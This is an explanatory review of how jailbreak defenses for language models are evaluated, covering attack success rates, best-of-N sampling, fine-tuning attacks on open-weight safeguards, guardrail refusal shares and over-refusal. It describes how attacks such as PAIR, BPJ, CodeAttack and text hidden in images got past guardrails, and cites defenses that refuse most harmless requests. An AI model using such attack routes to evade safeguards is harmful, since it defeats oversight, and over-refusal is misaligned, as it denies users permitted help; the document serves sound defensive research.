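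Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, compared the two kinds on 35 harmful requests that are hard to get past a guardrail. They used PAIR and BPJ, a search attack in which the attacker learns only whether the guardrail blocked each query. An attack counted as successful once the guardrail let the harmful request through, whatever the model would have answered. They also designed two adaptations for each attack:

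| Attack | ASR, stateless guardrail | ASR, stateful guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| BPJ, unmodified | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, unmodified | 80% | 9% |
| BPJ, adapted | Not tested | 97% and 100% |
| PAIR, adapted | Not tested | 100% and 100% |

The top two rows are a fair comparison at equal budgets, up to 250,000 queries per request for BPJ and 9,600 for PAIR. They show that remembering earlier queries stops the unmodified attacks, but the bottom two rows show that it doesn't stop an attacker who adapts.

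The empty cells matter because the adapted attacks did better against the stateful guardrail than the unmodified ones did against the stateless guardrail. Sabolić and colleagues suspect that the adaptations also helped the attacks get past the part of the guardrail that judges single queries. If so, the adapted attacks might break a stateless guardrail faster than they broke the stateful one, and the stateful design might still increase the effort an attack takes.

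The query counts can't settle this without the missing test. On ten easier requests, unmodified BPJ needed up to about 12,000 queries to get past the stateless guardrail, while an adapted version needed up to about 3,000 to get past the stateful one. It is more likely that the adapted attack is better than that adding a memory made the guardrail easier to break.

For one adaptation, Sabolić and colleagues did include good controls on the attacker's side. They ran versions of the attack without the feature they believed made it succeed, including two that changed the queries in a comparable way. Only the version with that feature succeeded, which is good evidence that they had found a real weakness in the design.

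Tuning PAIR made it more successful even without adapting it to the stateful design. Better instructions and settings raised its attack success rate from 9% to about 26%, and ten times as many queries raised it to 49%. The 9% in the table is therefore partly due to default settings and a limited number of queries.

Rewriting the instructions for the classifier that judges single queries then improved the defense. The tuned PAIR attack's success rate fell to 0% on 15 requests, although one of the adapted versions still succeeded 87% of the time. The rewritten instructions don't involve remembering earlier queries, so a stateless guardrail with the same instructions would be the right control for that 0%.

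## How much can one attack, one setting or one attempt show?

Even an attack re-tuned to the defended model is only one attack, and which of two defenses works better against it can depend on the model tested. Xie and colleagues tested two defenses against CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a programming task. The defenses were circuit breakers and DeepRefusal, which deletes the refusal direction at random during training. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.2% with DeepRefusal and 45.7% with circuit breakers. On Mistral-7B, it was 73.5% with DeepRefusal and 15.4% with circuit breakers.

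Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. On Llama-2-7B, circuit breakers did much worse than plain refusal training against CodeAttack but far better against prefilling, which succeeded 5.4% of the time against circuit breakers and 64.5% against refusal training.

The strongest attack also differs from model to model. In CASCADE, Luo and Han tried 19 attacks on six undefended models. One attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2 and 100% of requests to Llama-3, while another, DSN, succeeded on 97% for Llama-2 and 30% for Llama-3. The first attack would be nearly useless for testing a defense on Llama-2, because its success rate could fall by at most 2 points. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which compares 30 attacks on 10 models with the same software and judge, also reports that success rates vary widely across attacks, even on newer models.

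### Average, worst attack and union

A test with several attacks produces an ASR for each, and researchers have to combine them. The average ASR gives every attack equal weight. The worst-attack ASR is the highest of these rates. The union is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, and it matters most if the attacker is willing to try every attack.

This choice affects how much credit a mechanism gets. Xie and colleagues' results for five attacks on Mistral-7B give these figures, where the control is DeepRefusal without direction removal:

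| | Original model | Control | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR (%) | 88.4 | 29.4 | 16.6 |
| Worst-attack ASR (%) | 95.8 | 92.5 | 73.5 |

In percentage points, the gains split as follows:

average: 72 = 59 + 13

worst attack: 22 = 3 + 19

The control achieved 82% of the reduction in average ASR but only 15% of the reduction in worst-attack ASR. It stopped prefilling attacks almost completely, but CodeAttack's ASR rose from 86.5% to 92.5%.

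Average ASR and worst-attack ASR can also rank defenses differently. Over six attacks on Llama-2, refusal training with harmful prefixes had a lower average ASR than circuit breakers (20% vs. 25%) but a higher worst-attack ASR (81% vs. 66%). The worst attack on both defenses was deletion of the refusal direction, which requires access to the model's activations. Without the two attacks that edit activations, the worst-attack ASR is 20% for refusal training and 42% for circuit breakers, so the ranking reverses again. The worst-attack ASR therefore means little unless the researchers say which attacks are possible.

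Neither measure determines the union. Suppose that three attacks each break 10 of 100 requests. The average and the worst-attack ASR are both 10%, but the attacks together break 10 requests if they all break the same ones and 30 if they never overlap. In general:

highest single ASR ≤ union ≤ sum of the ASRs (at most 100%)

To calculate the union, researchers need a record of which requests each attack broke. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) kept such a record in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, where they ran PAIR on an undefended Mistral-7B with three sets of instructions for the language model that rewrites the requests. After three rounds of rewriting, the three sets had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%, and together they broke 88% of the requests.

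The union also had three times as many tries as any one set of instructions, which may explain part of the increase. After a single round, the three sets together broke 48% of requests. The best set alone, given three rounds and therefore the same number of queries, broke 69%. To find out what variety adds, Maple and colleagues would have needed to compare the union with three runs of the best set.

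Some attacks depend far more on their settings. Maple and colleagues also tested an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the harmful request in that code. Across 36 settings on the same Mistral model, the highest ASR was 81%, the average was 16%, and the union was 100%. Fifteen of the settings never succeeded, so a researcher who used one of them would measure an ASR of 0% with any defense or with none.

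CodeAttack's results also depend on its settings. Maple and colleagues point out that its attack success rate on Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, rose from 24% to 74% when the programming language changed. The reversal between Llama-3 and Mistral might therefore change with another version of the attack.

### One try or fifty

If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is:

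1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try of an attack on a model has a 1% chance of success, the attack success rate (ASR) will be 1% in a one-try test and 39.5% in a best-of-50 test, where one success in 50 tries is enough. Comparing a one-try ASR with a best-of-50 ASR is therefore meaningless.

The number of tries also changes a mechanism's apparent share of the gain. In an invented example, a single try succeeds 10% of the time on the undefended model, 2% on a control with same-data refusal training and 1% on the defended model. If every request is equally hard, the results are:

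| Tries per request | Undefended ASR (%) | Control ASR (%) | Defended ASR (%) | Drop from refusal training (points) | Drop from mechanism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 46.8 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 63.6 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The mechanism always halves the chance that a single try succeeds, but its share of the overall drop in success depends on the number of tries. It accounts for a ninth of the drop with one try and two fifths with 50. With 500 tries, there is almost no drop to explain.

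Real requests differ in difficulty, so allowing more tries can reverse the ranking of two defenses. Suppose one defense always fails on 10 of 100 requests and never on the other 90, while another has a 2% chance of letting any request through on each try. With one try per request, the first defense has an ASR of 10% and the second 2%. With 50 tries, the first is still at 10%, but the second reaches 64%. The second defense is safer only if the attacker makes five tries or fewer.

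Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. An attack that makes random small changes to the text did worse than a rival on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They model the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, this gives:

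ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C / N^α

The constants C and α depend on how the chance of success varies across requests. To halve the share of unbroken requests, an attacker needs twice as many tries if α is 1 and nearly six times as many if α is 0.4. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries to within 2 points on average. The formula assumes independent tries, so it doesn't fit attacks like PAIR, in which each try builds on the last.

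A measured ASR of 0% doesn't rule out many successes over repeated tries. If none of 100 independent tries succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). If every request had a 3% chance of success per try, 50 tries at each would break about 78% of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the same statistical bound when a search finds no jailbreak, and reports a minimum cost to the attacker instead of calling the model unbreakable.

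*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons run each attack with its original settings, which gives some attacks more tries than others. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attack that repeatedly rewords the request had an ASR of 64% on Vicuna-7B, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, had 32%. But the rewording attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception had an ASR of 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewording attack also went from five starting points to one.

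*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if every try succeeds, so its ASR falls as the number of tries grows. This is a reasonable measure of an attack's reliability, but a defender usually has more reason to worry about a single success.

### What is the ASR supposed to estimate?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that researchers should define before measuring it. The definition must state which responses count as harmful, what population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries count toward one success.

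They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

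One of their examples of incoherence is an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which compared GCG with an attack that changes only how the model picks its next word. On Llama-2-13B, GCG had an ASR of 31% and the new attack had 89%. But GCG produced one answer per request, while the new attack produced 392 (8 in each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time.

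Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama-2 models, collecting 49 answers per request in every setting. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, which make the choice of words most random. The ASR for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one, which is enough over 49 tries. The settings therefore mattered mainly when combined with repeated sampling.

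A simple control for any attack with many tries is to send the original request, unchanged, the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this 50 times for each of 160 requests to Llama-2-7B at a high temperature, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 83%. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each, the best had an ASR of 88% on this model and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap may not reflect a real difference. The earlier comparison gave the unchanged requests only one try, which produced an ASR of 31% and made the jailbreaks look much more useful.

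Other teams got much lower figures from repeating plain requests to Llama-2 models. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The ASR rose from 0% with one answer per request to 50% with 100, or about 42% when they informally read the answers themselves. In Luo and Han's tests, the ASR on Llama-2 rose only from 4% with 5 tries to 9% with 80, while on Vicuna it rose from 58% to 98%. The studies used different temperatures, requests and judges, so researchers can't reuse another paper's resampling baseline.

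The 83% figure may be high partly because of a problem with measurement validity. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. If a model answers harmless requests, the ASR rises although nothing harmful has happened, and a defense that blocks them looks safer than it is.

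Errors by the judge can also invalidate a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured ASRs are 46% and 60%.

### Running the same attack again

Chance can affect the outcome of a whole attack as well as a single answer. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning attacks, in which someone with a copy of the model's weights trains the model further to remove its safeguards. These attacks differ from jailbreak prompts, but tests of defenses against them have the same problem.

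Qi and colleagues re-tested two defenses meant to survive further training by an attacker. One of them, RepNoise, pushes the activations behind harmful answers toward random noise. Its developers had tested it with the attacker's training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B after the same attack.

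The other defense, TAR, is meant to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and keep it from coming back. On a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, the defended model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

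Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' own training software with a standard trainer and kept the main settings. The attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise then gave no visible protection compared with the undefended model. The original figures fell within the range of Qi and colleagues' repeated runs, so TAR's developers probably got favorable results by luck and not through carelessness.

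The TAR paper also reported an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two trained small adapters instead of all the weights, and those two broke the defense. If two attacks succeed completely and the other 26 fail completely, the average success rate is still only 7%.

Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several random seeds, since a defender can't choose the attacker's seed. The control then needs the same number of runs, because the worst result of five runs is usually worse than the result of a single run.

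### Nineteen attacks and fifteen defenses

CASCADE avoids several of these problems. Luo and Han sorted their 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack within a group the same number of queries, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. They counted a request as broken if any version of the attack succeeded within that budget, so attacks with more versions got fewer tries per version. Every group also had a baseline of plain requests with the same budget.

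Some attacks did worse than this baseline. Plain requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, but three well-known templates that tell the model to play an unrestricted character succeeded at most 1% of the time on either model. Luo and Han dropped that whole group of attacks and kept five attacks from the other four groups.

They started with 15 defenses, all guardrails or prompt changes. They kept the defenses and combinations that least damaged models' ordinary answers, and tested only those against the five attacks, on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They calculated the percentage reduction in attack success rate (ASR) for each attack, then averaged across attacks. The average reductions for single defenses ranged from 2%, for two optimized protective texts, to 80%, for WildGuard, a guard model that screened the user's input. No single defense was best on every measure.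 The most secure combination they recommend reduced the ASR by 97%. On two newer models and a mostly different set of requests, their three recommended combinations reduced it by 85% to 100%.

Even with these averages, a combination can still be weak against one attack. The smallest recommended combination reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 87%. It could reach that average by stopping four of them completely and cutting the fifth's success by only about a third.

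A more basic objection is that all 19 attacks are static, meaning that nobody designed them to beat these defenses. Luo and Han chose them by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. They reply that choosing attacks against particular defenses could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack on every defense would take too many resources. Both points are fair, but they don't make the selected attacks adaptive. Testing more attacks lowers the risk that one lucky or unlucky choice decides the result, but it doesn't remove the bias from using only static attacks.

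A fixed set of attacks is therefore better at exposing weak defenses than at confirming strong ones. The two protective texts barely reduced the ASR of attacks that weren't designed to get around them. An attacker who takes the texts into account should do at least as well, so CASCADE gives good reason to reject them. The guardrails' 97% reduction is closer to an upper limit, because an attacker who knows about the guardrails can look for prompts that get past them.

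## Did the guardrail refuse, or the model behind it?

When a guarded system refuses an attack, the refusal can come from the guardrail or from the model behind it. A paper that reports only the whole system's refusal rate credits the guardrail with the model's refusals as well as its own.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by counting block messages. The guardrails they tested screen the input. When one of them flags a request, the software returns a fixed refusal message and never queries the model, so no request can produce both a block and a model refusal. The researchers counted every response identical to the fixed message as a block and had a judge model look for refusals among the rest. The guardrail's share is then:

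guardrail share = blocks ÷ (blocks + model refusals)

Researchers can do the count without new queries, because they already save the responses in such tests. The match has to be exact, since a search for similar text would also pick up some of the model's own refusals.

Only someone who knows the guardrail's message can count blocks this way. An outsider testing a company's chatbot would have to infer them from clues such as response times. Some guardrails send no message. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. To count these cases, a tester would need a record of each time the classifier fired.

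### Three settings, three shares

Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models that also accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.

In one setting, each request was an image of text, accompanied by a harmless written instruction to answer the question in the image. WildGuard received only the written instruction and blocked none of the 100 requests, so every refusal came from the model.

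In another test, the requests were written as text and disguised as either programming tasks (CodeAttack) or problems in formal logic. WildGuard checked the disguised text and blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests that were stopped.

In the last setting, the models received the same disguised text, but the researchers gave WildGuard the plain request behind it. WildGuard blocked 98 requests and the models refused about one, which makes its share 99%. The attack success rates (ASR) for the disguised requests, in percent, were:

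| Model and disguise | No guardrail | Guardrail reads the disguised text | Guardrail reads the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, programming | 57 | 48 | 1 |
| InternVL3, formal logic | 39 | 25 | 1 |
| Pixtral, programming | 60 | 44 | 1 |
| Pixtral, formal logic | 51 | 31 | 1 |

When WildGuard read the text an attacker would actually send, it lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 points instead of 38 to 59. A paper that printed only the first and last columns would make it look like a nearly perfect detector of disguised attacks.

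The 0% setting differs from the other two in wording as well as in its use of pictures, because its requests were plainly worded. The fairer comparison is with the same plain requests sent as text, and WildGuard blocked all 100 of those. Moving the words into a picture therefore cut the share it blocked from 100% to 0%. WildGuard blocked none of the pictures, including 200 with harmless requests, because it never received them.

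Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guardrail produced a minority of the refusals when it read the disguised text. For the programming disguise, this depends on how we count responses in which the model refused but also gave some harmful help. There were 13 of these on InternVL3 and 14 on Pixtral, and the 41% to 45% range for the guardrail's share counts them as refusals. Excluding them leaves 28 guardrail blocks and 21 model refusals on each model, which raises the guardrail's share to 57%.

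### What the defense is allowed to read

The 99% setting cannot occur in deployment because it gives the guardrail the plain request behind the disguised text. An attacker sends only the disguised text, and the plain request exists only in the evaluator's dataset.

The evaluator's plain request is a much better input than a real decoder would supply, so the setting is a poor stand-in for a guardrail with a decoder that turns disguised text back into plain language. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, tested real decoders by having a model restate each request in plain words before the guardrail read it. Guardrails blocked 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 18% to 27% of those decoded from CodeAttack. Across a wider set of nine attacks, the guardrails blocked 61% to 76% of the decoded requests.

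Access to the plain request inflates some defenses' results more than others, depending on how they use it. Giving WildGuard the plain request lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 24 to 47 points. It made no significant difference for SemanticSmooth, which rewords the input several times and takes a vote among the answers. SemanticSmooth generates every candidate answer from the disguised text and uses the plain request only to choose among them.

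ECSO, a defense for models that read images, fell in between, at 12 to 36 points. It works in up to four steps:

1. The model answers the input as usual.
2. If the input includes an image, the software asks the model whether its own answer was harmful.
3. If the model replies that it was, the software asks it to describe the image.
4. The model answers again, with the description in place of the image and an instruction to be harmless.

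Each prompt in steps 2 to 4 contains a copy of the user's request. In a test with disguised attacks, the evaluator decides whether that copy is the disguised text or the plain request.

Without an image, ECSO returns the model's first answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured its benefit by attaching an unrelated picture to the disguised text, which activates ECSO's other steps. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO then lowered CodeAttack's success rate from 68% to 5% when its prompts contained the undisguised request. When they contained the text the attacker had sent, the rate fell by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

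Those two figures come from different dates, and companies can change hosted models between runs. When the team collected both versions in a single run, ECSO's benefit with the disguised text was 11 points. Supplying the plain request still inflated the benefit by 23 to 49 points in all four combinations of model and disguise that they repeated. Attaching the picture to the undefended models changed the ASR by no more than 6 points, so the picture itself doesn't explain the difference.

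### A prediction that failed

Zhang and colleagues had registered a prediction that the plain request helps ECSO most in step 2, where the model judges its own answer, because that judgment decides whether ECSO intervenes. To test this, they supplied the plain request to one step at a time on InternVL3 and Pixtral.

Using the plain request in step 2 changed the ASR by at most 4 points, and none of the changes was significant. Using it in step 4 lowered CodeAttack's ASR by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral. The ASR fell because the plain request replaced the attack in the last prompt, not because ECSO became better at detecting attacks. The model was answering an ordinary harmful question accompanied by an instruction to be harmless, so the test no longer measured resistance to the jailbreak.

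The evidence for this explanation is strongest for CodeAttack on Pixtral. Giving all three steps the plain request lowered CodeAttack's attack success rate by 23 points on Pixtral and 36 on InternVL3, so the last step alone accounts for only half of the effect on InternVL3. With the formal-logic disguise, no single step made a significant difference on either model.

### How the plain request gets in

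An evaluator can supply the plain request by accident. ECSO's published code builds all its prompts from a single field for the user's question. One field is enough for ordinary questions, but a disguised attack has two texts, the plain request and the disguised prompt, and the code doesn't have a separate field for each. If the evaluator fills the field from the dataset, ECSO gets the plain request and the test runs without an error.

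Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark of image jailbreaks. The benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text side by side, without marking which is which. One of the four programs keeps them apart and documents the difference. The researchers found no published results inflated by this mistake, so the audit shows that it is easy to make but not that it is common.

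The confirmed cases are in the team's own code for *Blind, Not Weak*, which they found had given ECSO and SemanticSmooth the plain request. Correcting this changed the two defenses' attack success rates by between −4 and +7 points, far less than the fall from 63 points to 3. There was little room for a larger change, because the test counted a request as broken if any of 11 attacks succeeded, and more than 80% of requests broke after the correction.

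Test data can leak information in a similar way. *VLSBench* (2024) gives examples in which the written question repeats the dangerous content of the picture, so a model could refuse without using the picture. *Blind, Not Weak* made this mistake with harmless requests. In an early version of its test set, each picture came with its request in writing, and a text-only guardrail blocked 74% of these inputs but none after the writing was removed.

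### Refusals emitted and harm prevented

Even with the right text in every field, the guardrail's share of the system's refusals does not measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A guardrail blocks 30 of 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 40 of the other 70 and gives harmful answers to 30, so the guardrail's share of the refusals is 30 out of 70, or 43%. We then send the same 100 requests to the model without the guardrail, and it refuses 25 of the 30 that the guardrail had blocked. The ASR is 35% without the guardrail and 30% with it:

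harmful answers prevented = blocks − blocked requests that the model refuses by itself

5 = 30 − 25

If the model had refused none of those 30 requests by itself, the ASR without the guardrail would have been 60%, and the guardrail would have prevented 30 harmful answers. The guarded test would show 30 blocks, 40 model refusals and 30 harmful answers in both cases, so only a run without the guardrail can distinguish them.

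The undefended run should use the same prompts as the defended run. An input guardrail passes unblocked requests to the model unchanged, so apart from randomness in the model or the judge, the two runs' results can differ only on blocked requests. If the researchers wrote new disguises for the undefended run, a 5-point difference could easily come from the wording. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write the formal-logic disguises, so they generated each one once and reused it in every condition.

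Their tests with plain requests show how much the model behind the guardrail matters. In this table, "text" and "image" refer to how the request arrived:

| Guardrail | Blocks per 100, text | Blocks per 100, image | InternVL3 ASR (%), text | InternVL3 ASR (%), image | Pixtral ASR (%), text | Pixtral ASR (%), image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | 8 | 45 | 60 |
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 59 |
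| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (text and images) | 99 | 98 or 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Llama Guard 3 in front of InternVL3 is a real, more extreme version of the invented example. It blocked 81 text requests and produced 84% of the system's refusals, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 5% with or without it. In front of Pixtral, it also blocked 81 requests, and the ASR fell from 45% to 9%.

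When the requests arrived as images, Pixtral's attack success rate was 60% without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guardrails, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. The text-only guardrails blocked nothing, so their results are in effect repeats of the undefended run, and the 1-point differences are noise. The drop to 2% is a real improvement, but GuardReasoner-VL also blocks many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and nobody had re-tuned the requests in this test to get past it.

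InternVL3 hid the same weakness in the text-only guardrails because it refused most of the image requests by itself. The system refused 91 of the 100 image requests with WildGuard and all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL. WildGuard produced none of the 91 refusals, while GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100. A company that compared only the refusal rates might think the two guardrails were nearly equal, and would discover the difference if it later replaced InternVL3 with a model like Pixtral.

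Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly found that taking a vote over scrambled copies of the prompt lowered attack success on Vicuna. With the same prompts, they found no reduction on Llama-2, which has stronger refusal training.

### Attacks that would have failed anyway

Even without a guardrail, a blocked attack might also have failed because the model wasn't capable enough to carry it out. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on AI agents that control a simulated household robot. When GPT-4o planned the robot's actions without a guardrail, 47.7% of attacks ended in simulated physical harm. Llama Guard 3 Vision, given only the written instruction, stopped 60% of attacks, and the share ending in harm fell to 20.1%.

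The guardrail therefore prevented harm in about 28 of every 100 attacks, less than half of the 60 it stopped. The agent would have refused or failed to complete the others. (It completed only 65% of harmless tasks without a guardrail, so failure was common.)

If the guardrail had stopped a random 60% of attacks, harm would have fallen to about 19%, so it was no better than chance at picking out the attacks that would have succeeded. But it was good at telling attacks from harmless instructions, of which it stopped only 2.7%.

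The comparison can also reveal problems in the count of interventions. RoboGuard, another guardrail in the test, intervened in 18% of attacks, but harm fell by 24 percentage points. If a guardrail affects the outcome only when it intervenes, harm can't fall by more than the intervention rate. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a rejected plan back to the agent for revision, but by their definition such a revision should count as an intervention. Either the count missed some interventions, or adding RoboGuard changed the agent's behavior in some other way.

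When a guardrail screens the model's output, researchers can get the undefended results with little extra work. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes a system in which the model always writes an answer and a guard model then decides whether the user sees it or a fixed refusal. If researchers save the hidden answers and have them judged, they can tell whether each block stopped a harmful answer or replaced one refusal with another.

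## Did the defense only make the model refuse more?

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% and is useless. A defense that only makes a model more likely to refuse also lowers the ASR, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The model therefore refuses more harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues, who measured guardrails' shares of refusals, came close to the extreme case with SAGE, a defense that wraps the user's message in instructions to analyze it first. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite against CodeAttack and on 100 plain harmless requests. They ran both tests with and without an unrelated picture attached:

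| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | CodeAttack's ASR (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69 | 11 |
| No defense, picture attached | 64 | 78 |
| SAGE | 31 | 91 |
| SAGE, picture attached | 1 | 100 |

SAGE with a picture (the last row) refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests on the three Gemini models tested. Attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count these refusals, so by that measure alone the defense would look near-perfect.

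In the second row, the picture made the undefended model refuse most harmless requests but barely hindered CodeAttack, so refusing more of one kind of input doesn't always mean refusing more of another. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the picture attached, SAGE lowered both refusals of harmless requests, from 63% to 23%, and the ASR of requests disguised as formal logic, from 38% to 3%.

### Comparing defenses at the same over-refusal rate

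Researchers can remove this confound by adjusting the defense and its control until both refuse the same share of harmless requests, then comparing their ASRs. This is easy with a classifier, which has an adjustable threshold. Zou and colleagues did this with probes when comparing them with circuit breakers. On Llama-3, both methods refused 6.2% of a sample of ordinary conversations.

Fine-tuned models have no such threshold. Researchers can instead train several versions, for instance with more or fewer harmless examples, and plot each version's ASR against its over-refusal rate. If the defense's curve lies below the control's, the defense stops more attacks while refusing the same share of harmless requests.

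Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, expresses the same idea in two numbers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) defines them as follows, where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

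A higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

Suppose an undefended model refuses 50% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, which gives a d′ of about 1.65. A defended version refuses 80% of attacks and 21% of harmless requests. Its d′ is still about 1.65, but c has fallen from 0.82 to −0.02, so the defense has only lowered the model's threshold for refusing. If the defended version had refused 80% of attacks and still only 5% of harmless requests, d′ would have risen to about 2.5.

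In that paper, system prompts mostly had the first kind of effect. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same method to show that even a blank image can shift a model's refusal threshold, which may partly explain the result for the undefended Gemini model.

### DeepRefusal's trade-off curve

Xie and colleagues published enough results to draw most of such a curve for DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B. For each value of p, the probability of removing the refusal direction during training, they also tested the model on 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The ASR below is the average over their six attacks:

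| Version | Average ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal training | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| p = 0 (refusal training with harmful prefixes) | 43.1 | 20.0 |
| p = 0.1 | 30.7 | 22.0 |
| p = 0.3 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
| p = 0.5 (the recommended setting) | 1.0 | 28.5 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| p = 1 | 0.1 | 49.5 |

Extra refusals can't explain DeepRefusal's lead over plain refusal training. At the recommended setting, DeepRefusal refuses fewer harmless prompts than the plain version. With p = 0.7, it refuses almost the same number as the plain version, but its average attack success rate (ASR) is 0.4%, compared with 60.1% for the plain version.

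The version with p = 0 is a tighter control, since it differs only in direction removal. DeepRefusal at p = 0.5 refuses harmless prompts 8.5 percentage points more often than this control, so some of its lower ASR could come from a lower threshold for refusing. That part is probably small, because raising p from 0 to 0.3 produces about three fifths of the fall in average ASR but adds only 7 refusals among the 200 harmless prompts.

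The signal detection formulas give a rough estimate of how much a change of threshold could do. GCG had an ASR of 50% at p = 0. If the model's ability to tell requests apart had stayed the same while over-refusal rose from 20.0% to 28.5%, GCG's ASR would have fallen to about 39%. It fell to 2%. (The estimate treats every failed attack as a refusal, which is not quite right.)

Raising p from 0.5 to 1 is a bad trade because it adds 21 points of over-refusal and lowers average ASR by less than 1 point. If only ASR were reported, p = 1 would look like the better setting.

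The over-refusal results favor DeepRefusal more clearly on other models. Compared with refusal training with harmful prefixes, it reduced over-refusal from 43.0% to 21.5% on Llama-2 and from 36.0% to 8.5% on Mistral, but raised it slightly on Gemma, from 28.5% to 30.5%. So the lower average ASR on Llama-2 and Mistral can't be due to a general increase in refusing.

Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for the original models, so readers can't tell how much over-refusal any of these versions added. They also trained on 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that look harmful, and tested on 200 different prompts from the same collections. Over-refusal may well be higher on unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests.

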